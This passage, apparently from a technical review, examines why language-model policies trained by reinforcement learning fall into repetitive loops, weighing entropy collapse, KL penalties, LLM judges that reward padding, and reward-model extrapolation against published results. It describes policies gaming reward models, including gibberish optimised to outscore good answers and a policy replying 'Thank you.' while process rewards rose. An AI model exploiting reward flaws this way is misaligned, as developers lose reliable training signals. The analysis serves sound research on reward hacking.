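Even so, changing the clipping rule can prevent the fall in entropy. The usual upper limit of 1.2 restricts only the less probable tokens. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops the increase, while a token with probability 0.9 never reaches the limit, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. When Jin and colleagues raised the limit to 1.28, a change known as Clip-Higher, entropy rose during training instead of falling.

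### How a narrow policy resembles a cold one

Lowering the sampling temperature also shifts probability towards tokens that were already probable, and in one idealised case RL does exactly the same thing to whole responses. Suppose that the reward rises by c points for each unit of log-probability that the reference model gives a response. Putting that reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

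π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + c/β).

This is the reference model with a temperature of 1/(1 + c/β) applied to complete responses. With c and β both equal to 0.1, the temperature is 0.5. The reward only has to be higher, on average, for responses that the reference model already found likely, as a reward for correct answers often is. It does not have to favour repetition.

The resemblance explains how a policy could start looping at a temperature that used to be safe. It also suggests a remedy, sampling the training responses at a higher temperature. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) tested this at NVIDIA on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Early in training, a temperature of 0.6 led to instability and falling rewards, while 1.2 gave steady improvement. But the higher temperature only delayed the collapse of entropy, because the policy kept sharpening while the temperature stayed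 fixed.

A fall in entropy just before loops appear is weaker evidence than it seems that narrowing caused the loops, because loops also lower entropy. Duan and colleagues found that the randomness of the next token drops almost to zero once verbatim repetition starts, and looping responses add many tokens to the average. Suppose that ordinary responses have 1,000 tokens and an entropy of 0.3, and that one response in ten loops for 8,000 tokens with an entropy of zero. The loops then supply 47 per cent of all tokens, and the average falls to 0.16, even though the other nine responses have not changed. To show that narrowing came first, researchers would have to measure entropy on text without loops, which few of them do.

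### Paying for randomness

An entropy bonus adds αH to the objective, where H is the policy's entropy and α sets the strength of the bonus. For a single choice among tokens with rewards r_i, the optimal probabilities are then proportional to exp(r_i/α). The optimum under a KL penalty has the same form, but that penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model, which gives nonsensical tokens tiny probabilities. The entropy bonus instead pulls it towards equal probability for every token in the vocabulary, including nonsensical ones.

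This makes the size of the bonus hard to choose. Suppose that one token earns a reward of 1 and 100,000 others earn nothing. With a bonus coefficient α of 0.05, the best policy picks the useful token 99.98 per cent of the time. With α = 0.1, it does so only 18 per cent of the time. These coefficients are much larger than those in real runs, which also involve many choices in a row, but developers see the same sensitivity. Jin and colleagues note that a large coefficient makes entropy rise rapidly, while a small one has no effect. A team that keeps raising the bonus to stop loops may make it too large and get gibberish instead.

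An adaptive bonus avoids some of this by applying only when entropy drops below a target. Luo and colleagues also intervene only at low entropy, but they adjust advantages instead. Whenever average entropy falls below 0.3, their method multiplies the advantage of the most surprising tenth of tokens in above-average responses by 1.1. When they applied the multiplier regardless of entropy, a value of 1.05 was enough to make entropy climb steadily, and values of 2 or more made it diverge. Any value from 1.05 to 1.5 kept entropy near the target when they applied it only at low entropy.

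### Low entropy without broken text

If a narrow policy inevitably looped, the runs with the lowest entropy should be the least accurate, because a looping response rarely reaches an answer. Jin and colleagues compared many training methods on five mathematics benchmarks, sampling 64 responses per problem. The table gives some of their results. Entropy-Adv adds an entropy term to the advantage, and KL-Cov limits policy changes on the tokens whose probability and advantage are most strongly linked.

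| Training method | Entropy | Average accuracy (%) | Problems solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | not listed | 20.40 | 68.35 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.12 | 74.39 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 44.99 | 71.26 |
| Entropy-Adv | 0.017 | 45.54 | 70.95 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.54 | 74.43 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.35 | 73.75 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 43.96 | 73.80 |
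| Advantages of zero or more only | 0.015 | 42.30 | 67.65 |
| Advantages of zero or less only | 0.884 | 42.70 | 73.49 |

Entropy-Adv ended with an entropy of 0.017 and an average accuracy of 45.5 per cent, compared with 0.197 and 43.5 per cent for KL-Cov. The low entropy is surprising because Entropy-Adv was meant to encourage exploration. An entropy of 0.017 evidently doesn't ruin a policy's text, but policies with very low entropy solved fewer of the problems at least once in 64 attempts (last column), presumably because their attempts were so alike.

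Average accuracy can't completely rule out loops, because most responses to the AIME problems were wrong under every method, and some of those may have been looping. But the policy's accuracy more than doubled from its level before RL, which could not have happened if the policy had generally collapsed.

The long run by Luo and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 5,000 steps using GRPO without a KL penalty. By about step 1,000, entropy was approaching zero and accuracy on AIME problems had peaked. Accuracy then levelled off over the remaining 4,000 steps but didn't crash. Their method held entropy near 0.3 and kept improving, reaching 44.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 37.1 per cent for GRPO. Entropy collapse had clearly stopped the policy from learning more, which is a serious problem for a developer but a different one from looping.

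The narrowing is common, but most narrow policies seem to write usable text, so something else must determine which of them loop. One candidate is the behaviour they narrow towards. If a policy has come to put nearly all its probability on one sound solution, it will write that solution again and again in response to the same prompt, but each copy may be free of repetition. It will loop if it has instead come to put nearly all its probability on restating the last step.

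### Loops when a rule checks the answer

Loops also spread in runs that use only verifiable rewards, where no reward model can be extrapolating.

*Scaling Up RL* gives the clearest case. The NVIDIA researchers trained on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles, and checked all the answers with rules or test programs. They compared four ways of handling entropy. With plain GRPO, entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. A small KL penalty (β = 0.0001), an adaptive entropy bonus, and the higher clipping limit from DAPO, a GRPO variant, each reduced the collapse to some degree. The researchers judged the adaptive bonus effective but sensitive to its target. They combined DAPO with the KL penalty and sampled at a temperature of 1.2.

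These protections did not prevent loops. In the third stage of training, the researchers added tasks with checkable instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. That stage ended when response length suddenly increased, mainly because the policy was repeating its answers and failing to produce the end token. In the next two stages, they penalised responses that didn't end properly, and responses became modestly shorter.

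This shows that loops can spread during RL without a learned reward model, even with measures against entropy collapse in place. It is weaker evidence that the optimiser caused the looping. Pipis and colleagues found that the starting model, which had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, already looped in most of its greedy responses. The rewards also did little to discourage looping, since a rule that checks only for a correct answer may not penalise a policy for repeating that answer until the length limit. The researchers published no repetition rates for the separate stages, so it is hard to tell whether RL increased the looping or merely failed to suppress it.

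Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *MiroMind-M1*, trained mathematics models with a rule-based checker and no KL penalty. To deter repetition, they subtracted a repetition score from each response's reward before computing advantages. The score is the share of the response that lies inside a detected loop, so a response of 8,000 tokens that starts to loop after 2,000 loses 0.75 points.

The penalty distinguishes responses that run past the length limit from wrong answers that end, since both would otherwise earn zero. Suppose that in a group of eight responses, four are correct, three are wrong and one loops to the limit. Without the penalty, the loop and the wrong answers all have an advantage of −1. A penalty of 0.75 on the loop lowers its advantage to about −1.8 and raises that of the wrong answers to about −0.6, so training now discourages looping more strongly than ending with a wrong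 answer.

Li and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model with and without the penalty, and report that training was more stable with it, based on accuracy on two years of AIME problems. They give no repetition rates for either run. The comparison therefore supports the view that repetition was destabilising a run that had no learned reward model, but it doesn't show how many loops the penalty removed or what caused them. Li and colleagues attribute the loops to the lack of a KL penalty, which lets the policy drift far from its starting point, but this model too had first been trained to imitate long written solutions.

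A policy without that imitation stage would make a cleaner test. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model by RL with rule-based rewards. DeepSeek's public description of the model lists endless repetition among its problems. These loops can't come from a learned reward model or from imitating a reasoning model. They don't show that the optimiser is the cause, though, because base models also loop and the description includes no comparison of the model's repetition before and after RL.

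### The Echo Trap

When agents that act over several turns collapse, warning signs can appear well before performance falls. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on four tasks. In three, a model with half a billion parameters chose between slot machines, pushed boxes around a grid, or crossed a frozen lake where it might slip. In the fourth, a larger model shopped on a simulated website. The environment supplied the rewards, minus 0.1 for responses in the wrong format. Training used an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.001 throughout.

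On the slot-machine and box-puzzle tasks, the policies improved for a while and then collapsed. Responses to the slot-machine task reasoned about the machines in varied ways early in training, but later repeated fixed phrases. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap, and suggest that RL amplified whichever reasoning shortcuts had been rewarded at first.

In their measurements on the frozen lake with PPO, the spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt dropped sharply at step 40, when performance was still close to its best. Average reward collapsed at around step 90, along with a spike in the gradient, which determines the size of an update. Runs were unlikely to recover after such spikes. Entropy was harder to interpret. It declined steadily in healthy runs, while rapid rises or erratic swings often accompanied a collapse.

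A shrinking spread of rewards could be dangerous because GRPO divides by the standard deviation when it calculates advantages, which removes the scale of the differences. Suppose that fifteen of sixteen responses earn the same reward and one loses 0.1 for a formatting slip. That response has an advantage of about −3.9, the same as if it had lost the entire reward. Trivial differences can therefore produce large updates when a policy does nearly the same thing every time. PPO, which estimates advantages with a separate network, collapsed later than GRPO in the slot-machine and box tasks, but GRPO was more stable on the frozen lake. Changing the optimiser therefore changed the outcome even when the task and its rewards stayed the same.

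Changing the mix of training prompts helped as well. Wang and colleagues ranked prompts by the spread of their rewards and discarded those with the smallest spread. On the frozen lake with PPO, keeping 75 per cent of the prompts delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50 per cent prevented it. The reward was the same in all these runs, so the collapse can't have been due to the reward alone. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a related failure in training a model to simulate computer environments. Training collapsed quickly when many samples shared a long opening, and taking only one sample from each recorded interaction solved the problem.

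These results are the best evidence that the optimiser and its data can degrade a policy by themselves, but they are mostly about repetition across responses. A policy in the Echo Trap writes much the same response to every prompt (cross-output collapse), but it need not repeat anything within a response.

Most of the same group returned to the problem a year later. In *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), they split the total variety of a policy's reasoning into two parts:

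H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

Entropy monitoring usually tracks H(Z | X), the variety in a policy's reasoning Z across responses to the same input X. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. A policy can keep H(Z | X) high while I(X; Z) falls to zero, by rotating through stock phrases that would suit any prompt. To detect this, the researchers check which prompt in the batch makes each piece of reasoning most probable. With 64 prompts and reasoning that ignores the input, the right prompt is identified only 1.6 per cent of the time. Across their runs, a measure of this dependence had a correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14.

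On one account, the policy stops responding to its input partly because of the usual protections, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. If all responses to a prompt earn about the same reward, the advantages vanish and the reward has almost no effect on the update. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus stay as strong as before, so they dominate the update, and neither depends on whether the reasoning suits the prompt. An entropy bonus can therefore keep entropy stable while the policy becomes less responsive to its input, so stable entropy doesn't prove that the optimiser is doing no harm.

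### Five updates in the PURE run

Cheng and colleagues recorded a collapse into genuine looping almost step by step. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PURE, their method of judging a response by its worst step. A process reward model scored the steps, and its rewards counted double in this run. A rule added one point for a correct final answer, but only about a tenth of the problems in their standard mixture had known answers. At each training step, the policy generated eight responses to each of 64 problems and was then updated once.

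Until step 360, training was stable, and wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than right ones. No right answer was highly repetitive or hit the length limit during this period. At step 361, some right answers were highly repetitive and hit the limit. By step 365, rewards and accuracy on MATH500 had dropped sharply. Repetition and length kept rising in both right and wrong answers until about step 380.

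Cheng and colleagues blame the policy's failure on repetitive responses that the rule marked correct. Some of these responses had been cut off at the length limit, so the rule must have found the right answer in unfinished text. Rewarding them taught the policy to repeat, Cheng and colleagues argue, and five updates were enough to wreck it.

They tested this by giving highly repetitive correct answers zero points instead of one, which did not help much. They say the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the suffix-overlap score doesn't detect. This is plausible, but zero was also a weak deterrent. It gave a repetitive correct answer the same reward as a wrong one, and the wrong answers had been the most repetitive for 360 steps. If none of the other responses to a problem was correct, a zero from the rule gave the policy no training signal. The rewards from the process reward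 model also stayed in place.

The process reward model could in principle have penalised the repetition, but Cheng and colleagues say it didn't because its training data, human judgments of whether each step is correct, contained no such patterns. Their account favours the extrapolation explanation, since it describes a reward model missing a failure outside its training distribution. However, they don't report how the model scored the repetitive responses at step 361, or test whether adding repetitive examples to its training data would have prevented the collapse. More correctness labels might not have helped, since they don't penalise repetition.

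The fall in rewards is harder to reconcile with extrapolation. In another of their experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned from the process reward model alone. At around step 270, the process rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and the policy was producing irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." A policy behaves this way when it has found text that its reward model overrates. In the repetitive collapse, however, rewards fell as the loops spread. The batch average at step 361 could hide a few high-scoring loops, but it could hardly hide a policy that had settled on looping because loops earned high rewards.

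The optimiser explanation fits the speed of the collapse. Five small updates are very few for learning a new behaviour, but they may be enough to make an existing one more common, and this policy had been looping in its wrong answers all along. That earlier looping also fits the language-model explanation, at least for where the loops came from.

The reward formula could also encourage some repetition. PURE approximates the worst step score by taking an average that gives low scores far more weight, rather than adding up the scores. With the weighting Cheng and colleagues normally used, a thousand repetitions of a step that scored 0.7 points above the worst one would raise the average by about a third of a point. A hundred repetitions would raise it by only 0.06, so this effect matters only for very long runs of very short steps.

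In this run, repetition in unrewarded answers went on for hundreds of steps without spreading, but training collapsed within five steps of repetition appearing in answers that the rule marked correct. This is good evidence that reward helped to spread the loops, and that their presence in the training samples was not enough on its own. It doesn't show which reward was responsible. If the usual mixture applied, the rule could give its point to only about 50 of the 512 responses at each step, while the process reward model scored them all. The researchers normally saved a copy of the policy every 50 steps, so restarting from step 350 with the process rewards switched off would test whether those rewards were responsible, using little extra compute.

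## How reward models actually score repetitive text

A policy gains nothing from producing repetitive text if its reward model scores that text well below ordinary text. The extrapolation explanation therefore holds only if reward models overrate repetition, or at least don't penalize it. Researchers can test this without RL by adding repetition to a fixed answer and measuring how the score changes.

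If repetition lowers the score, the reward model discourages looping. A smaller β strengthens this effect, because under the formula for the optimal policy, a drop of d points divides the odds of the repetitive version by e^(d/β). The rest of the reward can outweigh the penalty, as it did when Gao and colleagues added up low but positive scores for filler steps. If repetition leaves the score unchanged, the reward model neither discourages nor encourages looping. It would push the policy towards loops only if repetition raised the score.

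Published tests have found all three results, and one scorer produced two of them as the number of copies grew.

### Adding copies to a fixed text

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the cleanest test of this kind. The researchers took 1,000 German texts, most of them a single sentence, each with two human English translations. They used one translation as the reference, appended 10, 20 or 30 copies of its last four tokens to the other, and scored the result. They also added copies to Wikipedia passages in the same way and scored them with GPT-2. Higher scores are better in every row of the table.

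| Scorer | Original text | 10 copies | 20 copies | 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.716 | 0.666 | 0.683 | 0.689 |
| BARTScore, tuned on news summaries | −2.168 | −1.889 | −1.721 | −1.652 |
| BARTScore, also tuned on paraphrases | −1.868 | −1.956 | −1.864 | −1.839 |
| GPT-2 (perplexity with a minus sign) | −21.81 | −15.48 | −10.70 | −8.08 |

GPT-2 and BARTScore rate text by its probability so, as expected, they end up scoring the repetitive versions higher. BLEURT, the closest of these scorers to a reward model because it was trained on human ratings, scored every repetitive version lower than the original.

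The penalty is small, though. With β = 0.05, the value from Pang and colleagues' translation experiment, a fall of 0.050 in reward lowers the odds of the version with ten copies relative to the original by a factor of about 2.7 under the optimal policy. With thirty copies, the fall is only 0.027 and the factor is about 1.7, although the translation ends in 120 tokens of nonsense. Even a moderate tendency to loop in the language model could outweigh this penalty.

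Oddly, the score also partly recovers. It falls by 0.050 points from no copies to ten, then rises by 0.023 from ten to thirty. BLEURT thus penalizes a policy for starting a loop, then weakly rewards it for continuing. Extrapolation might explain this, since BLEURT's training ratings covered very few repetitive translations, but He and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Pang and colleagues found that repetitive and ordinary long translations had nearly equal average BLEURT scores, 42.7 and 42.3. But these results show that repetition lowers the BLEURT score when the rest of the text stays fixed. The penalty may shrink in long translations, or the averages may have hidden it by pooling different source sentences.

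BLEURT is an old translation metric, but *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models built for chatbots. The ten models ranked near the top of a public leaderboard in December 2024. The leaderboard's test set, RewardBench, pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response, and a reward model is accurate when it scores the better one higher. In one of their 28 tests, the researchers appended five empty phrases to the prompt and to both responses, choosing each time between "and true is true" and "and false is not true".

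This hardly changed the rankings. Nine of the ten models lost between 0 and 7 percentage points of accuracy, with the largest fall from 92 to 85 per cent, and the tenth model's accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. Other changes reduced accuracy far more. When the researchers added the comment "bad" to every line of the better programs and "good" to every line of the worse ones, the accuracy of the model that had fallen to 85 per cent in the first test dropped from 93 to 22 per cent.

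This test doesn't show whether the reward models penalise repetition. Both responses received the filler, so a reward model that took ten points off each would have the same accuracy as one that added ten points to each. Wu and colleagues note that some changes moved the raw scores a great deal while leaving the rankings almost intact. Comparing each response's score with the score of its own padded version would answer the question without new human judgments.

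Their remedy for brittle reward models might make loops harder to deter. They trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores, which cut the average loss of accuracy on ordinary chat prompts from 15.3 to 7.9 points. The training aims to keep the score the same when the meaning is the same. Repeating a sentence doesn't change its meaning, so a reward model that fully met this aim would give a response the same score with or without loops. They trained only on paraphrases, and whether the effect extends to repetition is an open question.

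### Saying the same thing twice in different words

Many developers now use a language model as the judge in place of a trained reward model. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether such judges rate answers higher when they are padded. They chose 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased list before the original, so a list of five points became a list of ten that made every point twice.

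Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases (91.3 per cent), while GPT-4 did so in two (8.7 per cent). All three judges correctly declared a tie between identical answers, so Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 were responding to the padding rather than choosing at random.

This is the clearest published case of a general-purpose scorer rewarding repetition. The padded lists repeat content rather than exact wording, so an n-gram count would barely detect the repetition. They resemble the stage that Duan and colleagues observed before verbatim loops, when a model repeats the same points in new sentences. A judge that rewards this kind of repetition could lead a policy towards verbatim loops without ever rewarding the loops themselves. Blatant repetition may be easier to catch. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 criticises an answer as repetitive because it keeps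 returning to the money supply.

Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 are long out of date, and recent tests of padding give mixed results. *Judging the Judges* (2026) expanded answers with filler and measured how strongly each judge preferred the longer version. Three of the models preferred it, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44, while GPT-4o showed almost no preference (−0.04) and a Claude model slightly preferred the shorter answer (−0.12). All of the models still favoured the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete.

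*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on the MT-Bench questions and found a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all of them, but warns against assuming that the bias has disappeared on other tasks. The two studies measure the bias differently, so their numbers are not comparable. Verbosity is also broader than repetition, since an answer can be wordy without repeating itself. It therefore makes sense for developers to test the judge that will supply the reward.

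### Two ways of using a judge, two repetition rates

A judge's attitude to repetition matters most when a policy trains on its verdicts. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories using a rubric, a checklist of qualities such as a coherent plot. In the standard method, the judge reads a story and gives it a single score between 0 and 1 for the whole rubric. After this training, the policy's n-gram repetition score had risen from 11.51 to 13.58. (The scale comes from a writing benchmark and is not a percentage of repeated n-grams.)

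In the researchers' own method, a frozen copy of the starting model compares the stories for a prompt in pairs, on one quality at a time. A story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, and every 100 steps they add another quality to the checklist. This method lowered the repetition score to 7.52, about a third below its level before training.

The researchers attribute the increase under the standard method to "judge insensitivity to lexical redundancy", which would mean that the scorer ignores repetition. They inferred this from the trained policies and did not score the same story with and without repeated phrases. Under the second method, the rate of repetition fell far below its starting point. This suggests that some judgments did count against repetition, at least indirectly, because scores unrelated to repetition would not have pushed the rate down so far.

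Part of the difference may come from how each method turns judgments into reward. Suppose the judge scores eight decent stories between 0.95 and 0.97, with the most repetitive one last. That story's reward is only about 0.01 below the group's average, and the version of GRPO that Motwani and colleagues used does not divide by the standard deviation, so the update hardly discourages it. In pairwise comparisons, the same story loses to all seven others and gets 0 against an average of 0.5, which makes the penalty for repetition about fifty times larger. Their runs with absolute scores give some evidence of this problem, since the training reward climbed close to its ceiling while the stories stopped improving.

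A loss of entropy could also explain the repetition. Entropy fell to 73 per cent of its starting value under the standard method but stayed at 93 per cent under the new one, and the researchers link the decline to the repetition. When they kept the pairwise comparisons but used the whole checklist from the start, entropy fell to 83 per cent within 300 steps, so adding the qualities gradually seems to help preserve it. Repetition scores for that run, and for their run with a growing checklist but absolute scores, would help to show which change mattered. The study gives only one repetition score per method, and an increase of two points in stories is far less severe than a policy that cannot stop repeating itself.

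### Unfamiliar text does not automatically score well

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that a top-ranked reward model gave strings of random tokens an average score of −3.42, compared with +17.48 for answers written by GPT-5. Gibberish optimised to score highly on the same reward model was full of repetitive fragments and averaged more than +33.

Both kinds of gibberish lie far outside the support of the training data, yet the random strings score terribly while the other kind scores almost twice as high as a good answer. Being outside the support is therefore not enough to earn a high score, and the rare strings that do score highly have to be found by some kind of search. The low score for random strings also suggests that extrapolation can lead a reward model to give strange text low scores, perhaps including simple loops.

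RL searches persistently for high-reward text, which gives the extrapolation explanation some support, but RL that starts from a fluent policy searches close to ordinary language. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how often such a search finds overrated responses. It trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on the preferences of a much larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgment, and then ran ordinary RL for three times as many steps as it took to reach the best policy. Only 7.6 per cent of the resulting responses to new prompts were overrated, meaning that the smaller reward model preferred them to the starting model's response and the gold model did not, whereas a search aimed directly at overrated responses succeeded on every prompt.

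The weaknesses already existed, and ordinary training mostly missed them. The optimised gibberish also mixed fragments from several languages. That is very different from an English sentence written forty times, so a high score for one does not imply a high score for the other.

### Does disagreement between reward models flag a loop?

Human ratings of loops are rarely available during a run, so it would be useful to detect extrapolation from the reward models' scores alone. One idea is to train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The models should agree on a text's score if the training data determine it. Otherwise the score should vary with the seed, so a wide spread would be a sign of extrapolation.

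*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found the pattern of differences between reward models that the extrapolation explanation predicts. For each task and model size, the team trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning five times from each of five separate pretraining runs. The models were almost equally accurate on familiar summaries, where the largest ones averaged 71.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But as a policy trained against one of them, their rankings of its outputs increasingly differed. The rankings differed more when the KL penalty was weak, and most between models from different pretraining runs.

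The spread is less useful for judging a single response. Bukharin and colleagues measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and the gold model's score. It was −0.05 for responses from the starting model, so disagreement was practically useless for predicting their quality. It was −0.70 for responses that a search had selected for high disagreement. The selection method may explain part of this stronger correlation, because the search favoured responses that the second reward model scored low, and that model had learned from the gold model's preferences. Still, it is reasonable to treat an extreme spread as a warning and to ignore a small one.

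Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, turned the spread into a penalty. Their reward for a response is

R = (mean of the scores) − λ × (variance of the scores),

taken over five reward models, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They also tried using the lowest of the five scores.

An invented example shows which loops this can catch. Suppose all five models give a good answer 1 point, and a loop scores 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The loop's mean is also 1, but its variance is 2.4, so with λ = 0.5 its reward drops to −0.2 and the good answer wins. If all five models give another loop 2 points, its variance is zero and its lowest score is 2, so it beats the good answer under either rule.

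Reward models do sometimes share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues show a long-winded reply that never addresses the user's request but that every reward model in their set scores as better than average. Policies trained on combined scores still wrote summaries that were too long when the reward was for quality, and too short when it was for factual accuracy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the number of reward models grows, their independent errors cancel out, but an error they all share remains, and the policy converges on the best response to the biased average.

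Loops may well belong to this second kind. If a loop scores well because it is long, and the reward models all learned from the same comparisons that longer answers are better, they will agree on its score. Low disagreement therefore doesn't show that the score is correct. It also doesn't show that the models learned the error from familiar text, since reward models built on the same pretrained network may extrapolate in the same direction. Coste and colleagues used five models of this type, which differed only in their random seeds. High disagreement about a loop would be much more informative, because it would show that the training data did not determine the score.

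### Loops from an ordinary run

Coste and colleagues also come closest to showing a reward model overrating a loop that arose in ordinary training, which the extrapolation explanation requires. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a single small reward model. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy named the right one and then called it "a major hub for a variety of airlines" three times in one paragraph, with several near-copies in between. Coste and colleagues describe such answers as scoring well on the reward model used in training and badly on a 7-billion-parameter gold model.

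They attribute this to the reward model, which scored long answers higher regardless of content. This makes the case harder to classify. Like the padding that Zhao describes, it could be partly an error learned inside the support and partly extrapolation.

The policies trained on five reward models with the variance penalty did better than the single-model policies. When a quarter of the preference labels were deliberately flipped, the gold model scored their answers higher 63 per cent of the time. Yet one of their printed answers, on cloud computing, uses the phrase "access the data quickly" five times. A single sample proves little, but this repetition is what one would expect if all five reward models scored longer answers higher.

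These scores support a modest version of the extrapolation explanation. BLEURT does penalise repetition, but weakly enough that an existing tendency to loop can survive. The evidence that reward models actively prefer loops is weaker. It comes from 2023 judges that scored paraphrased lists highly, scorers that correctly measure probability, gibberish found only through a dedicated search, and the small reward models in the Seattle example.

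Even that example doesn't settle the question, because the gold model is itself a reward model and may share some of the smaller one's errors, and Coste and colleagues give no scores for the individual answers they print. The missing evidence is a set of loops from an ordinary run, scored by the reward model that trained the policy and rated by people. Each loop should appear both in full and cut off where the repetition begins, so that the two versions differ only in the repeated text. If the reward model scored the full versions higher and the raters preferred the short ones, the reward model would be overrating repetition. If both rated the short versions higher, researchers would need to look for the cause in the reward formula, the language model or the optimiser. A few hundred such pairs would probably be enough, far fewer than the tens of thousands of comparisons used to train a reward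 model.

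## What a KL penalty does to a loop, and what its success proves

When a policy starts to loop during RL, a team may raise the KL coefficient β and see the loops stop. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, whose outputs resemble the reward model's training text. Teams therefore often conclude that the policy had drifted outside the reward model's support and that inaccurate scores there caused the loops.

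A KL penalty against the reference model does steady many runs, and Lambert describes it as the most popular way of restraining RL from human feedback as of 2026. But its success doesn't show that the reward model was extrapolating. The penalty limits distance from the reference model, and for loops this can differ greatly from distance from the reward model's training data. The penalty also acts on most of the causes that rival explanations propose.

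### The price of a loop

Training software usually charges the penalty token by token. In the form given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the charge for token y_t is

β × [ log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ],

where y_<t is the response so far. The reward model's score normally arrives only at the end of the response.

Suppose the reference model enters a certain loop in one response in a million, and the trained policy enters it almost every time. Entering the loop adds log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, to the KL divergence (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). Once inside, the reference model continues the loop with probability 0.99 per token, and the policy with probability 0.999, so each looping token adds log(0.999/0.99), or about 0.009 nats. By comparison, a coherent answer of 1,000 tokens adds 100 nats if the policy has shifted each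 token by 0.1 nats, making it about 10 per cent more probable than before.

| Part of the response | Charge in nats | Charge in reward units at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the loop | 13.8 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 tokens inside the loop | 9.0 | 0.45 |
| Loop in total | 22.9 | 1.1 |
| Coherent answer of 1,000 tokens | 100 | 5 |

Most of the loop's KL penalty comes from entering it, and very little from staying in it. The total penalty for the loop is less than a quarter of that for the coherent answer. When the reference model continues the loop with probability 0.99, the penalty inside it is at most −log 0.99, or 0.01 nats, per token, even for a policy that never leaves. If self-reinforcement raises that probability to 0.9999, another 1,000 tokens add at most 0.1 nats.

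*From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, states a general bound. Let E be the set of next tokens that would extend a repetition, with probability p(E) under the reference model and q(E) under the policy. Then

q(E) ≤ p(E) + √(KL/2),

where KL is the divergence between the two next-token distributions at that point. If p(E) is 0.01 and the divergence is 0.1 nats, the policy repeats with probability 0.23 at most. If p(E) is 0.99, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the bound rules out nothing.

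The penalty can also discourage a policy from leaving a loop. Suppose the policy learned to leave with probability 0.1 per token, where the reference model leaves with probability 0.01. Its penalty would average 0.14 nats per token in the loop, more than fifteen times the penalty for the policy that had become more likely to stay.

The KL divergence added by entering a loop depends entirely on how often the reference model loops. If it looped in a tenth of its responses, entry would add 2.3 nats instead of 13.8, and a very strong penalty would then hold the policy near that rate of looping. Some small reasoning models loop far more often than that under greedy decoding, though less often at the usual training temperatures. Entry may also be more gradual than in the example. Duan and colleagues saw models make the same points again in new wording before they repeated any text word for word.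 If the reference model readily does this, the policy can approach the loop with little added KL.

Occasional loops barely raise the average KL divergence that engineers monitor. If the policy enters the one-in-a-million loop in 1 per cent of its responses, entering it adds about 0.08 nats to that average.

### Why success fits several explanations

A stronger penalty helps if the reward model is extrapolating, because it keeps more of the policy's text near the text in the comparisons that model was trained on. It also helps if the optimiser is causing the repetition, because it pulls the policy back towards a reference model with more varied token choices, as the entropy experiments at NVIDIA suggest.

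A strong enough KL penalty also stops loops when the reward formula gives repetition a high score. Suppose the loop in the example earns 130 points because the formula adds up a thousand low but accurate step scores. At β = 0.05, the penalty of 1.1 points is too small to matter. At β = 10, the penalty is about 229 points, which exceeds the loop's reward. The coherent answer would then incur a penalty of 1,000 points, so the policy would also stop learning, but the loops would disappear without any change to the reward model.

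If raising the KL coefficient β removes the loops, that is evidence against the claim that the policy simply inherited them from the reference model. If the reference model looped as often as the policy under the same decoding settings, pulling the policy towards it could not remove the loops. The fix therefore shows that training had made looping more common, but little else.

Runs without a learned reward model confirm that a KL penalty can help in ways other than limiting reward-model extrapolation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics and code with rule-based rewards in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*. When they removed the KL penalty, entropy dropped, repetition rose and training collapsed. There was no learned reward model to extrapolate, but an engineer who saw only the repetition, and its disappearance when the penalty was restored, might have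 blamed one.

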